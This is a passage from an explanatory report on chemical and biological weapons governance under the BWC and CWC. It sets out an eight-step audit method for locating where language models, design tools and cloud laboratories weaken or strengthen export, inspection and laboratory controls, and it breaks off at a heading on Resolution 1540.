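# Mapping the governance of chemical and biological weapons and the points where AI affects it

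## The ban on chemical and biological weapons and the idea of a governance web

Chemical weapons harm by poison and biological weapons by disease. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban them. These treaties bind states, but other people do most of the work of prevention. Customs officers license exports, laboratories decide who may handle dangerous microbes, companies that sell chemicals or made-to-order DNA check who is buying, and someone has to investigate suspicious illnesses. Developers of artificial intelligence have recently joined them, because their systems can answer questions about chemistry and biology and can design molecules. Together, these laws, institutions, commercial checks and professional norms form a governance web. No part is sufficient alone, and a new technology may damage one part without affecting another.

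### What counts as a weapon in law

The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) for states that have not yet joined the convention, describes a biological weapon as an agent plus a means of delivery. The agent may be a living organism such as a bacterium, virus or fungus, a toxin (a poison that comes from an animal, plant or microorganism), or a synthetic substance similar to a toxin. The target may be people, livestock or crops.

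Under Article I of the BWC, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts that peaceful purposes do not justify. The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The article does not explicitly ban use, but UNODA writes that the convention "effectively prohibits" it, which is reasonable because nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring or keeping it.

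The CWC defines chemical weapons in three parts, in the text of Article II published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. The first part covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), except where the owner intends them for a permitted purpose. The second covers munitions and devices designed to release such chemicals, and the third covers equipment designed for use with those munitions. The three count "together or separately", so a store of precursors can be a chemical weapon before anyone has filled a shell.

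Toxins meet both definitions. The BWC explicitly covers them, "whatever their origin or method of production". The CWC covers them because it defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made (treaty text, University of Oslo). Ricin, a plant poison, is therefore both a toxin under the BWC and a toxic chemical under the CWC. *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022), a survey by academics in Britain and Bulgaria, uses the term "mid-spectrum" agents for this overlap and includes bioregulators, substances that regulate processes in the body.

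The overlap matters in practice because only one of the treaties has a supporting organisation with laboratories. In October 2026 Britain backed an OPCW plan for a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

### Two treaties, one inspectorate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still build them and keep them for retaliation. For a time, a single treaty to close that gap was conceivable. *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* recounts that a British initiative in the later 1960s separated the two kinds of weapon, more for political reasons than technical ones, because a biological treaty looked easier to get.

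The BWC took effect on 26 March 1975. Article IV requires each state to take the domestic measures needed to implement the ban. Under other articles summarised by the United Nations (2025), states must consult one another about problems (Article V), help a state endangered by a breach (VII) and implement the treaty without hampering peaceful biology (X), and they may ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach (VI). A small unit in Geneva supports the treaty's meetings. States have agreed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research, but the treaty has no inspectors, and negotiations on a protocol that would have created them collapsed in 2001.

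Many people call the convention weak for this reason. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the Geneva negotiations, agrees in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. He also points out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the treaty's half-century, though many commentators feared they would, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the same fifty years without the treaty.

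The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons. They must destroy any they have or have abandoned on another member's territory, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, provides a summary of these duties. The convention also forbids using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

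Members must also let inspectors in. In *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, Heydenrych explains that OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles and regularly visit sites that could make weapons, their precursors or chemicals with both civilian and military uses. By 31 August 2024, they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Heydenrych rightly stresses the word "declared". The OPCW can investigate and report, but it is not an enforcement agency.

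Both treaties have nearly universal membership. The CWC had 193 states parties when they met in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Israel has signed the CWC but not ratified it, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither, according to an OPCW paper reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

Published counts of BWC members differ by one. UNODA gives 189 in its 2026 edition, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the same number for December 2025 in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. UNODA's figure is safer because UNODA also names the states that are not members. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti,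 Eritrea and Israel have not signed. Those eight and the 189 members make 197 states, which is also the total for the CWC. Egypt and Israel are the only states outside both treaties.

### Why the law needs both purposes and lists

Both treaties define what they forbid by its purpose, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner has it for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* emphasizes that prohibition is the default, with exceptions for only four purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

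The amount of a toxic chemical must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that tests protective masks can justify having a very small quantity but would struggle to justify tonnes.

A control list, by contrast, names particular chemicals, pathogens, pieces of equipment or software, and anyone who deals in them has a legal duty, such as applying for a licence or making a declaration. The CWC has three such lists, called Schedules, which identify the chemicals subject to verification. An entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, which, as the OPCW explains, lets officials monitor many of them without listing each one. The BWC has no list of its own. Lists of pathogens and laboratory equipment come from national governments and the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls.

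Chlorine shows why a government needs both the Schedules and the general-purpose criterion. Waterworks disinfect with it, and factories use it to make plastics and medicines. No Schedule lists it, and if one did, many ordinary businesses would have to file declarations that gave inspectors almost no useful information. Yet armies have used chlorine as a weapon, from the First World War to the Syrian civil war. Under the general-purpose criterion, a cylinder of chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to gas people with it.

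The criterion on its own would give officials little to act on until it was too late. A customs officer cannot tell a buyer's purpose from a shipping document, but can check a chemical's name against a list. Lists let officials act before anyone has proved intent, and with the criterion, the ban does not depend on the lists being complete.

The ban and the Schedules are easy to confuse. Heydenrych writes that the convention does not cover every toxic chemical and gives chlorine as an example, but that is true only of the Schedules. The distinction matters when looking for gaps. If a chemist or an AI model devises a harmful molecule that no list names, making it for use as a weapon is already illegal, but there is no routine check that might catch it.

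### From a web of deterrence to a web of prevention

The idea of a web began with doubts about treaties. In 1993 Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, argued that no arms-control regime was certain to work completely, and that governments should add other measures to form a "web of deterrence". Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in their *Introduction* to *A Web of Prevention*, trace the phrase further back, to discussions of NATO's nuclear strategy. Pearson's use of it reflects that origin, since he had hostile governments in mind, and a British defence paper of the same year referred to restricting a potential violator's "room for manoeuvre".

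By 2001 Pearson had moved to the University of Bradford and changed the name to a "web of reassurance". The Cold War was over, and the public wanted protection from terrorists as well as from states. Both versions had four elements.

| Element | Web of deterrence (1993) | Web of reassurance (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Comprehensive, verifiable and global arms control | A strong international and national ban that reinforces the norm |
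| Control of materials | Broad monitoring and control of exports | Controls on handling, storing, using and transferring dangerous pathogens |
| Protection | Effective defensive and protective measures | Preparedness, including response plans that people have rehearsed |
| Response | Determined action against acquisition or use | Determined action against use or the threat of it, from sanctions to armed intervention |

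The control of materials changed most. In 1993 the concern was goods that crossed a border. By 2001 it also included materials stored in domestic laboratories, so the people who run laboratories had become part of the governance web.

In 2002 the International Committee of the Red Cross launched an appeal on biotechnology and weapons, aimed largely at life scientists, and called for a "web of prevention". A year later it complained that those who could help tended to concentrate on one part of the answer, such as the BWC, biosafety rules, disease surveillance or counter-terrorism, and seldom acted together. It compared the task to fire prevention, which is a good comparison because a city with building codes and smoke alarms still keeps a fire brigade and a law against arson. A committee of the US National Academies used the same analogy in 2006 for what it called a "web of protection", and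 wrote that it could not envision any "silver bullet".

The 2007 volume edited by Brian Rappert and Caitríona McLeish covers one part of the web, the governance of life sciences research. Feakes and colleagues justify this focus by noting that international law already bans the weapons, so attention has to shift to the knowledge, tools and techniques behind them, which vaccine plants and farms also use. The chapters' topics include codes of conduct, education, research oversight, export controls and secrecy. In one chapter, Brian Martin examined the experiences of past whistleblowers and found that official channels rarely gave them the protection people expect. A diagram of the web may therefore include whistleblowing procedures that don't work in practice.

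### Web, regime and network

Scholars have used two other words for much the same set of arrangements. "Regime" comes from the study of international relations, where Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition is the usual one. In his account, a regime consists of the shared standards and ways of reaching decisions that lead states and others to expect much the same conduct from one another on a particular subject. Julian Perry Robinson applied the idea to chemical weapons in 1985. Analysts who think in terms of a regime look at what states have agreed and whether they still expect one another to keep to it. Britain made a judgement of this sort in November 2026, when it warned in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since states signed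 the CWC.

The word draws attention away from companies, laboratories and individuals. According to Feakes and colleagues, governments in the 1990s focused almost entirely on strengthening the BWC, and few officials in any country had an overview of all the measures against biological weapons.

The term "network" became popular after that effort failed and after the attacks of September 2001. It draws attention to who deals with whom, inside and outside government. Twenty-three scientific and professional bodies attended a BWC expert meeting in 2005 as guests, and the European Union had a Geneva non-governmental organisation run an outreach programme. Someone thinking in terms of a regime could easily overlook both. But a map of contacts doesn't show how much control they provide. It might link a DNA company to the police without showing whether the law requires the company to report anything,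 or whether a report has ever led to an arrest.

The word "web" draws attention to whether one measure would catch an act that another missed. Its weakness is that it encourages optimism, because it suggests plenty of backup when several measures may depend on the same control list and fail together. Feakes and colleagues consider the choice of word "largely immaterial" so long as the elements are in place. That is probably true for diplomats, but it is less true for an audit, where the word affects what the auditor writes down. "Web" is the better choice for an audit only if the auditor checks whether each supposed backup is independent.

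### The objection from public health

Some critics would prefer a governance web with fewer controls. In June 2006 Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, warned in the *Guardian* that millions of people would soon have expertise in biotechnology and that one person could cause widespread disruption. He wanted scientists to forgo risky or unethical experiments. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, replied that worldwide surveillance and regulation would be "foolish and wicked". He argued that natural pathogens such as HIV and influenza kill millions, unlike weapons agents. If American and European universities refuse to train Sudanese students in pathology, he argued, Khartoum will lack a capable public health service, and everyone will be worse off the next time a virus spreads down the Nile.

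Feakes and colleagues answer that the web "is not intended to block out all light", and that its supporters want only to make the development or use of biological weapons less likely. They concede a good deal here, but leave open how much medical training or research a control may hinder before it does more harm than good.

A better reply starts from Pearson's four elements, which include preparedness. Preparedness in Sudan requires Sudanese pathologists, so a rule that keeps them out of training damages the web, and an audit should record that damage. Anderson therefore has a strong case against particular controls but a weak one against having controls at all. States still disagree about which controls are justified. Article X of the BWC calls for the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and Guthrie reported from Geneva in August 2026 that transfer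 controls remained among the hardest subjects, with exporting countries defending their right to decide and importing countries objecting to refusals.

### Three kinds of AI

At the same meeting, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He saw both new security challenges and opportunities for medicine in this. The term "AI" is too broad for an audit because different systems affect different parts of the governance web.

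Language models learn to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, which enables them to answer questions, explain scientific papers and write computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers now also let them work as agents, which use other software to carry out a series of tasks. Their advice matters most for the governance web, because some safeguards have relied on expertise being scarce, and a language model can provide some of the help that a tutor or colleague would. How far it can replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, has to be tested experimentally.

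Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, to predict or design molecules. Chemical tools predict how a compound will behave or work backwards from a molecule to its ingredients (retrosynthesis). These tools affect control lists most directly, because a new design may not match any listed item.

According to Heydenrych's report on an OPCW conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, the most important message on chemistry was that open retrosynthesis tools could let people with little training make chemicals that only professionals could make before. Heydenrych also writes that an expert still has to check the output. These claims are in tension, and the report cites no experiment that would resolve it, so the first is best read as a serious worry among specialists.

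Laboratory automation uses robots and software to carry out experiments, sometimes for remote customers. SIPRI lists it with AI and synthetic biology as technologies that are making the life sciences faster and more accessible. Automation may reduce the need for manual skill, and it removes colleagues who might have noticed something odd. But a company that runs experiments for others can ask who its customers are and keep records of their orders. The three technologies can also be used together. For example, a language model working as an agent can operate a design tool and send the result to an automated laboratory.

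Defenders can use AI as well. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an initiative on using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. Heydenrych suggests that AI could scan satellite images, watch for unusual sales of precursors and help the OPCW to rely less on lists and more on assessments of risk. But according to the same article, about 70 per cent of import and export data cannot be verified, and any errors in trade records will affect the results of a system that searches them for suspicious sales.

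## How to map the web and find where AI touches it

Auditing the governance web means listing its controls and asking whether AI changes how well each one works. Any control where it does is an interaction point. The hard part is usually identifying a control's unstated assumptions. Export licensing, for example, only helps if a weapons programme has to buy something from abroad.

### Starting from an attack or from the controls

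One way to look for weak points is to imagine an attack or accident and trace it step by step. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a toolkit for American policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces two chains of events. In one, a malicious person makes and releases a pathogen or toxin. In the other, a legitimate laboratory has an accident. Both begin with planning (an idea, background reading, sometimes the design of a modified organism) and continue through physical steps, from getting materials to exposure and possible spread.

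Batalis gives policy options for each step. At the idea stage, one option is to improve disease surveillance and methods for tracing a pathogen to its source, because a person who expects to fail or be caught may never begin. Rules for AI models are one tool among many, and Batalis notes that they would prevent only some kinds of biological harm.

Following the chains also exposed a gap in American research oversight, most of which works through conditions on federal money and so doesn't cover research with other funding. The Federal Select Agent Program is an exception, since anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers certain high-risk pathogens or toxins must register with it. *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), also starts from the making of a weapon in an appendix of expert assessments of AI and weapons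 development pathways.

The alternative is to start from the controls. The SIPRI paper *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) matches four functions of the ban on biological weapons to the legal instruments behind them.

| Function | What states do | Legal instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Production and laboratory oversight | Regulate facilities that handle relevant agents | BWC Articles I and IV |
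| Export controls | Prevent transfers that could help a weapons programme | BWC Article III, Resolution 1540, Australia Group lists and guidelines |
| Reporting and transparency | Share information and show that they are carrying out their duties | BWC Article V, yearly BWC reports, reports under Resolution 1540 |
| Cooperation and assistance | Exchange knowledge and materials for peaceful purposes and help one another build capacity | BWC Article X |

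This scheme covers only biological weapons. Smith and her co-authors use it to look for places where AI and distributed ledgers (shared records that reveal tampering) could help. They do not look for places where AI does damage. The four functions also leave out investigating an attack and punishing the people responsible.

The two starting points lead to different questions about the same thing. A cloud laboratory, for example, is a company that runs an automated laboratory for remote customers. On Batalis's chains it is part of the physical work, and the obvious question is whether the company checks its customers. An auditor who starts from the controls comes across the same company under several of them. Export officials have to decide whether instructions and results that cross a border count as a transfer. Officials who watch purchases of chemicals and equipment will see the company's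 orders but not the customer behind an experiment. The laboratory's regulator may know the building well but nothing about who uses it from another country.

An auditor who starts from the controls does not have to guess the attack in advance, or write down a plan that might help someone carry it out. The inventory also includes parts of the web that no attacker passes through, such as peaceful assistance under Article X or the diplomacy that keeps states in a treaty.

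But an inventory shows little about the relative importance of controls, because a minor reporting form gets a row just as the customs service does. It also leaves out controls that nobody has created. Batalis found the gap in oversight by following research from one step to the next, and a list of existing rules could easily have hidden it. A sensible audit therefore starts with the existing controls, then uses a few scenarios, described in general terms, to look for missing ones.

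### What to ask about AI

SIPRI's functions help an auditor organise the controls but not decide what to ask about AI. The Harvard Sussex Program, a University of Sussex research group that studies chemical and biological weapons policy, has developed several frameworks for deciding what to ask.

In *AI-anxieties in the chemical and biological weapons prohibition regimes*, Ghionis, Hutton and colleagues (2023) examined four fears about AI. They considered such fears both real and imagined, and argued that many are not fundamentally different from fears about other technologies. They concluded that governments could amend and extend existing arrangements and did not need entirely new ones. That may well be right, but an auditor should treat it as a hypothesis, since some gaps may need a new rule.

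The program's researchers also interviewed specialists and began a Delphi study, which questions experts in several rounds. The University of Sussex's *Calming the storm* reports that many of the concerns they found were either very general or limited to very specific scenarios. An audit can work between these extremes. It can replace a claim that is hard to check, such as "AI makes biological weapons easier", with one that a licensing officer can examine, such as that AI lets a buyer avoid a particular licence.

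Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a 2024 classification from the program that separates what AI can do (capabilities) from how it might pose a risk (challenges). People often confuse the two. Predicting which molecules are toxic is a capability, but it challenges the web only if someone was held back by a shortage of toxic molecules. Sundaram notes that many toxins are already well known.

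At that year's conference of CWC members, Ghionis and Lele (2024), in *Keeping Pace with Advances in AI and Converging Technologies*, set out four lasting challenges to the treaty:

- Perceptions of utility: AI may make chemical weapons look more useful to a state or group.
- Circumvention and proliferation: AI may open new ways around the obstacles that hold a weapons developer back.
- Creeping legitimisation: some uses of AI may make activities at the edge of the ban seem normal.
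- Normative divergence: regions with different AI capacities and policies may drift apart in their commitment to the ban.

Circumvention is the only one of these that is easy to find by checking controls one at a time, because the others concern whether people still believe in the ban.

Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, restated the four challenges and urged delegates to look beyond the laboratory to radicalisation, logistics, the storage and spread of agents, and disinformation about who was responsible. In this version, normative divergence means that AI may lead states and others to reconsider the strategic value of chemical weapons. This is hard to distinguish from perceptions of utility, so the 2024 wording is more useful for an audit.

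The program's most ambitious framework consists of the "Web of Acquisition" and the "AI Impact Dimensions". Ghionis (2025) presented it in *Towards a broader view* at a London meeting on biosecurity. The web covers how people acquire weapons, whereas Pearson's 1993 web was made up of controls. Ghionis meant the framework to help researchers and policymakers make assumptions explicit, map interactions and identify where AI may alter motivations, feasibility or visibility, taking into account who the actor is. He did not offer it as a way to assess risk or choose a policy, so an audit has to do both separately.

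Visibility is the easiest of these to forget. Someone could use AI to flood the internet with false accounts of an attack, which would make the investigators' work harder without making any weapon easier to build. An auditor who asked only about feasibility would examine laboratories and suppliers and miss the false accounts.

### The audit in eight steps

The procedure below combines these works with earlier ideas about the web. It is not an official protocol, and someone auditing a single treaty or country could reasonably merge some steps.

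1. Set the scope: which weapons, which countries, which kinds of AI, and which people might misuse them. Batalis advises policymakers to identify the scenario they are targeting before they choose a tool. Sundaram adds that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do and absorb. A lone novice and a state laboratory therefore need separate answers.

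2. List the actors, their tools and the institutions. Batalis lists the main American oversight bodies. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of experts from 14 countries names newer participants, including cloud laboratories, software vendors, publishers and AI developers.

3. Sort the entries by function: prohibit, deny materials, oversee laboratories, report, detect, investigate, punish and assist. Denying materials, overseeing laboratories, reporting and assisting are adapted from SIPRI's table. Prohibition and punishment correspond to the first and last of Pearson's four elements. Detection and investigation are separate here because different people often do them. "Materials" includes equipment, software and know-how.

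4. For each entry, record its legal basis, the information it depends on and the assumption behind it about how people develop weapons. The legal basis follows SIPRI, and the attention to assumptions follows Ghionis. The information column is an addition, and its main purpose is to reveal controls that are likely to fail together.

5. Ask whether AI alters the assumption. This is where the Harvard Sussex questions belong. The auditor first describes what the AI can do, and then asks whether that changes anyone's motivation, the feasibility of a weapon or the chance that somebody notices.

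6. Classify the effect as weaken, bypass, unchanged or strengthen. These categories are part of the synthesis. AI weakens editorial review if journals receive more risky manuscripts than their reviewers can examine. It bypasses a check on purchases if the person no longer has to purchase anything. It leaves the legal ban unchanged, because of the general-purpose criterion. It strengthens licensing if it helps an official to find the right entry on a control list. One control can have several effects, and "unchanged" is worth recording because it tells a government where AI gives no reason to spend money.

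7. Grade the evidence. A simple scale, also part of the synthesis, has three grades. An effect is "observed" if someone has recorded it in real use, "tested" if an experiment or exercise has produced it, and "argued" if specialists infer it from how the technology and the control work. A treaty text can settle what a rule covers, but it is no evidence of what AI does to the rule in practice.

8. Name who could repair the gap, and check that they have the power to do it. Batalis and the OPCW working group both link recommendations to particular problems. "The international community" is not an acceptable entry.

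### The inventory

The table below covers the whole web. An audit of one country would replace general entries such as "laboratory regulators" with the names of specific offices.

| Actor | Main tools | Functions | What gives the tools force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Resolution 1540, inquiries into suspected BWC breaches, sanctions | Prohibit, investigate, punish | UN Charter |
| UN Secretary-General | Investigations of alleged chemical or biological attacks | Investigate | Mandate from UN member states |
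| BWC members and their support unit | The ban, consultations, yearly reports, help for victims of a breach | Prohibit, report, assist | Treaty, with a political agreement behind the yearly reports |
| OPCW | Declarations, inspections, investigations, training | Report, detect, investigate, assist | CWC |
| Australia Group | Shared control lists and guidelines | Deny materials | Informal agreement, carried out through national law |
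| Export licensing offices and customs | Licences, checks on goods and buyers | Deny materials, detect | National law |
| Legislatures, police and courts | Criminal offences, searches, prosecutions | Prohibit, investigate, punish | National law |
| Intelligence agencies | Monitoring of foreign programmes and suspects | Detect, investigate | National law |
| Public health and veterinary services | Disease surveillance, laboratory tests, treatment | Detect, investigate, assist | National law and international health rules |
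| Laboratory regulators | Registration, inspections, lists of dangerous agents | Oversee laboratories | National law |
| Laboratories and their biosafety committees | Risk assessments, access rules, records | Oversee laboratories, report | Law, funding conditions, institutional policy |
| Research funders | Review of risky proposals, conditions on grants | Oversee laboratories | Funding agreements |
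| Journals and publishers | Review of manuscripts with potential for misuse | Deny materials (know-how) | Editorial policy |
| Professional societies and universities | Codes of conduct, teaching | Prohibit (by custom) | Professional norms |
| DNA and RNA suppliers | Synthesis screening | Deny materials, detect | Company policy, with legal or funding rules in some places |
| Chemical and equipment suppliers | Customer checks, reports of suspicious orders | Deny materials, detect | National law and company policy |
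| Cloud laboratories | Customer checks, review of requested experiments, logs | Deny materials, oversee laboratories, detect | Company policy and the laws that apply to laboratories and exports |
| Vendors of chemical and biological design tools | User checks, filters, tests before release | Deny materials (know-how), detect | Mainly company policy |
| Developers of general AI models | Tests before release, refusals, monitoring of use | Deny materials (know-how), detect | Company policy and some law |
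| Non-governmental organisations, journalists and whistleblowers | Independent monitoring, disclosure | Detect, report | Custom, with uneven legal protection |

The last column shows how much the web changes from top to bottom. States created the older institutions by treaty or statute, but many of the actors that AI has brought in decide for themselves how much to check, and the results vary. The working group found that some vendors of software for planning chemical synthesis do little or nothing to verify their users.

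Online services and installable programs need separate records, even when they perform the same task. A vendor that runs a service on its own computers can refuse a customer, keep a log or add a filter, but these controls don't affect open-source programs that people install on their own machines.

Journals belong in the inventory because their editors decide whether to publish details that could be misused. In 2025, the US National Academies brought editors and professional societies together to discuss the benefits and risks of publishing computer models of biological systems, and what safeguards could apply at publication.

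Every row also needs a date, because a mechanism's legal basis can change. Batalis's December 2024 list of American mechanisms includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order and its accompanying framework required sellers of synthetic DNA for federally funded projects to attest that they screened customers' orders. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. An auditor who copied the entry a few months later would have recorded a control without noticing that its legal basis had changed. The same list includes the standard American manual on laboratory biosafety, which many laboratories treat as authoritative even though it is guidance, not a regulation.

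### One record in full: inspecting chemical plants

OPCW inspection of chemical plants is a useful test of the method because its legal basis is unusually strong and AI seems, at first, to have little to do with it. Its functions are reporting and detection. Companies supply most of the information that inspectors check, and their governments pass it to the OPCW.

The OPCW working group reported in March 2026 that about 90 countries submit declarations, in any of six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages, and staff have to type in the data. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. As a result, the secretariat lacks the structured, machine-readable records it would need to search for inconsistencies and trends.

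The rest of the record concerns four assumptions behind the inspections. Three are about weapons programmes and one is about the OPCW's own capacity.

| Assumption | What AI could change | Effect | Evidence | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals that matter are on the Schedules | Software may suggest harmful chemicals or production routes that the Schedules do not cover | Bypass | Argued | CWC members, by amending the Schedules; the OPCW, by looking for omissions |
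| A weapons programme handles quantities that inspectors can notice | Advice from AI does not in itself reduce the amount a military stockpile requires | Unchanged | Argued | Nobody, on account of AI |
| Production happens at an industrial site known to the government | Remote laboratories may separate the person who plans the work from the chemicals and equipment | Bypass for small-scale work, unchanged for bulk production | Argued | Cloud laboratories and the governments that regulate them |
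| OPCW staff can compare what states declare | Software may digitise, translate and search declarations | Strengthen | Argued | The OPCW and the states that submit declarations |

The Schedules have the clearest problem. The working group writes that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It recommends that the OPCW use AI tools to find such gaps before others do. AI did not create the problem. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and CWC members agreed to add Novichok agents to the Schedules only in 2019. Inspectors have some access to large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, so a missing entry does not put a plant wholly out of reach. The auditor should attribute to AI only what it adds to the gap, and record that this amount is still uncertain.

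The entry for quantities is the most open to dispute. "Unchanged" is a reasonable verdict for both small amounts and military stockpiles, because plant inspections were never likely to catch someone who wanted a little poison, and a stockpile still takes bulk production. The verdict would have to change if someone designed and made a far more toxic chemical, since a stockpile might then need less of it. A computer's prediction of toxicity would not be enough to change the verdict, because the prediction may be wrong and the chemical may be impossible to make or store.

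On industrial sites, the working group writes that AI tools and remote laboratories together could "in principle" support the design and synthesis of complex molecules without the user handling ingredients or operating equipment. Monitoring that relies on purchases might then give "only a partial picture". Automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, and the group cites a RAND study that identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations. Even if RAND missed several, the list would be short enough for governments to contact every company. The companies' records of users and experiments could also give investigators information they rarely get from a private workshop.

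The case for using AI to strengthen declarations rests mainly on a comparison with nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which also receives states' reports in a mixture of languages and formats, has begun to develop AI tools that extract information from them. Its staff preserve the original wording and make the decisions themselves. The working group wants the OPCW to begin with a small pilot under close human supervision. The proposal is sensible, but it is not yet evidence that AI would help inspectors find a violation. States could also solve part of the problem more simply by sending their declarations in a standard electronic format.

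The last column shows a difficulty with several of the repairs. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the working group acknowledges. It can follow the group's recommendations to keep a list of software vendors, warn them about the risks and help national authorities recognise signs of misuse, but it cannot make a vendor check its customers. National governments can require such checks, but open-source software may have no vendor to carry them out. In that case the useful repair is elsewhere in the web, perhaps with the companies that sell the chemicals.

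### How an audit can mislead

A completed table can make the web look safer than it is, and the most common reason is probably double-counting checks that share a weakness. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous order in ten. If their failures are independent, a dangerous order has a one in a hundred chance of passing both. If both compare orders with the same list and fail only when an item is missing from it, they miss the same orders, and the chance stays at one in ten. The chance that checks A and B both fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed). The two cases differ only in the second term, which a diagram of the web doesn't show.

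Batalis recommends layers of safeguards across several steps, which is good advice to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. The information column is a rough way to check this. Declarations of chemical trade do fairly well because the OPCW can compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports, so a false declaration by one government may conflict with an honest one by the other. The two declarations are still not fully independent, since both governments may have relied on the same false invoice.

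Informal norms are easy to miss because they have no legal basis to enter in the table. Many chemists would not need to check the law before refusing to work on a weapon. Written codes such as The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which promote the responsible practice of chemistry, capture only some of these norms. The working group cites research suggesting that codes work best when scientists, policymakers and security specialists stay in contact, so an auditor learns little from recording that a code exists.

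AI may affect these norms without touching any formal control. Sundaram suggests that people could use AI to shape public narratives about whether biological weapons are useful or necessary. This claim rests on argument and would be difficult to test. An auditor can still apply Ghionis and Lele's questions about utility, legitimacy and divergence to the web as a whole, because they will not come up in a row-by-row review.

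An auditor can also mistake the existence of a control for its effectiveness. Smith and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic several national regulators postponed many inspections and built up backlogs. The laws remained in force, so an inventory based on legal texts would have looked the same as the year before. For each row, the auditor should therefore ask for a recent example of the control in use, such as the last licence officials refused or the last laboratory they inspected. If nobody can provide one, the entry should say so, but it should not call the control a failure without further evidence, because the lack of an example may mean that nobody tried to break the rule or that nobody checked.

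## What treaties, export controls and national laws cover

A legal text shows what a government has forbidden and who has to act, but not whether anyone complies. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the BWC, and it took defectors to expose the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Duties that depend on a person's purpose are hard to apply to AI because a company that runs a chatbot rarely knows what a user is planning. Duties that depend on a control list are also hard to apply, since governments wrote the lists with chemicals, microbes and machines in mind.

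### What the two treaties require

The ban in Article I of the BWC covers physical things such as agents and equipment, but not information, and it does not mention research. Article III forbids states to transfer any of these things "to any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on helping others make them names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, the article forbids transferring a weapon to a terrorist group but not helping the group make its own.

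Article IV obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its control. It lets each state choose its measures and does not explicitly require a criminal law.

The CWC is stricter. Article I, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. Article II defines a precursor as an ingredient at any stage of production "by whatever method", so a production route that software discovered is treated the same as one from a textbook. Article VII requires each member to pass criminal laws applying the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory and to its own citizens anywhere, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

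Some governments have gone beyond this minimum. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) copies the treaty's purpose test and applies it to Indian citizens abroad. It also covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies, which Article VII does not require. Pakistan's ordinance, which the human rights organisation Derechos reproduces, forbids helping anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity. Either provision could in principle apply to an AI company.

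### Resolution 1540

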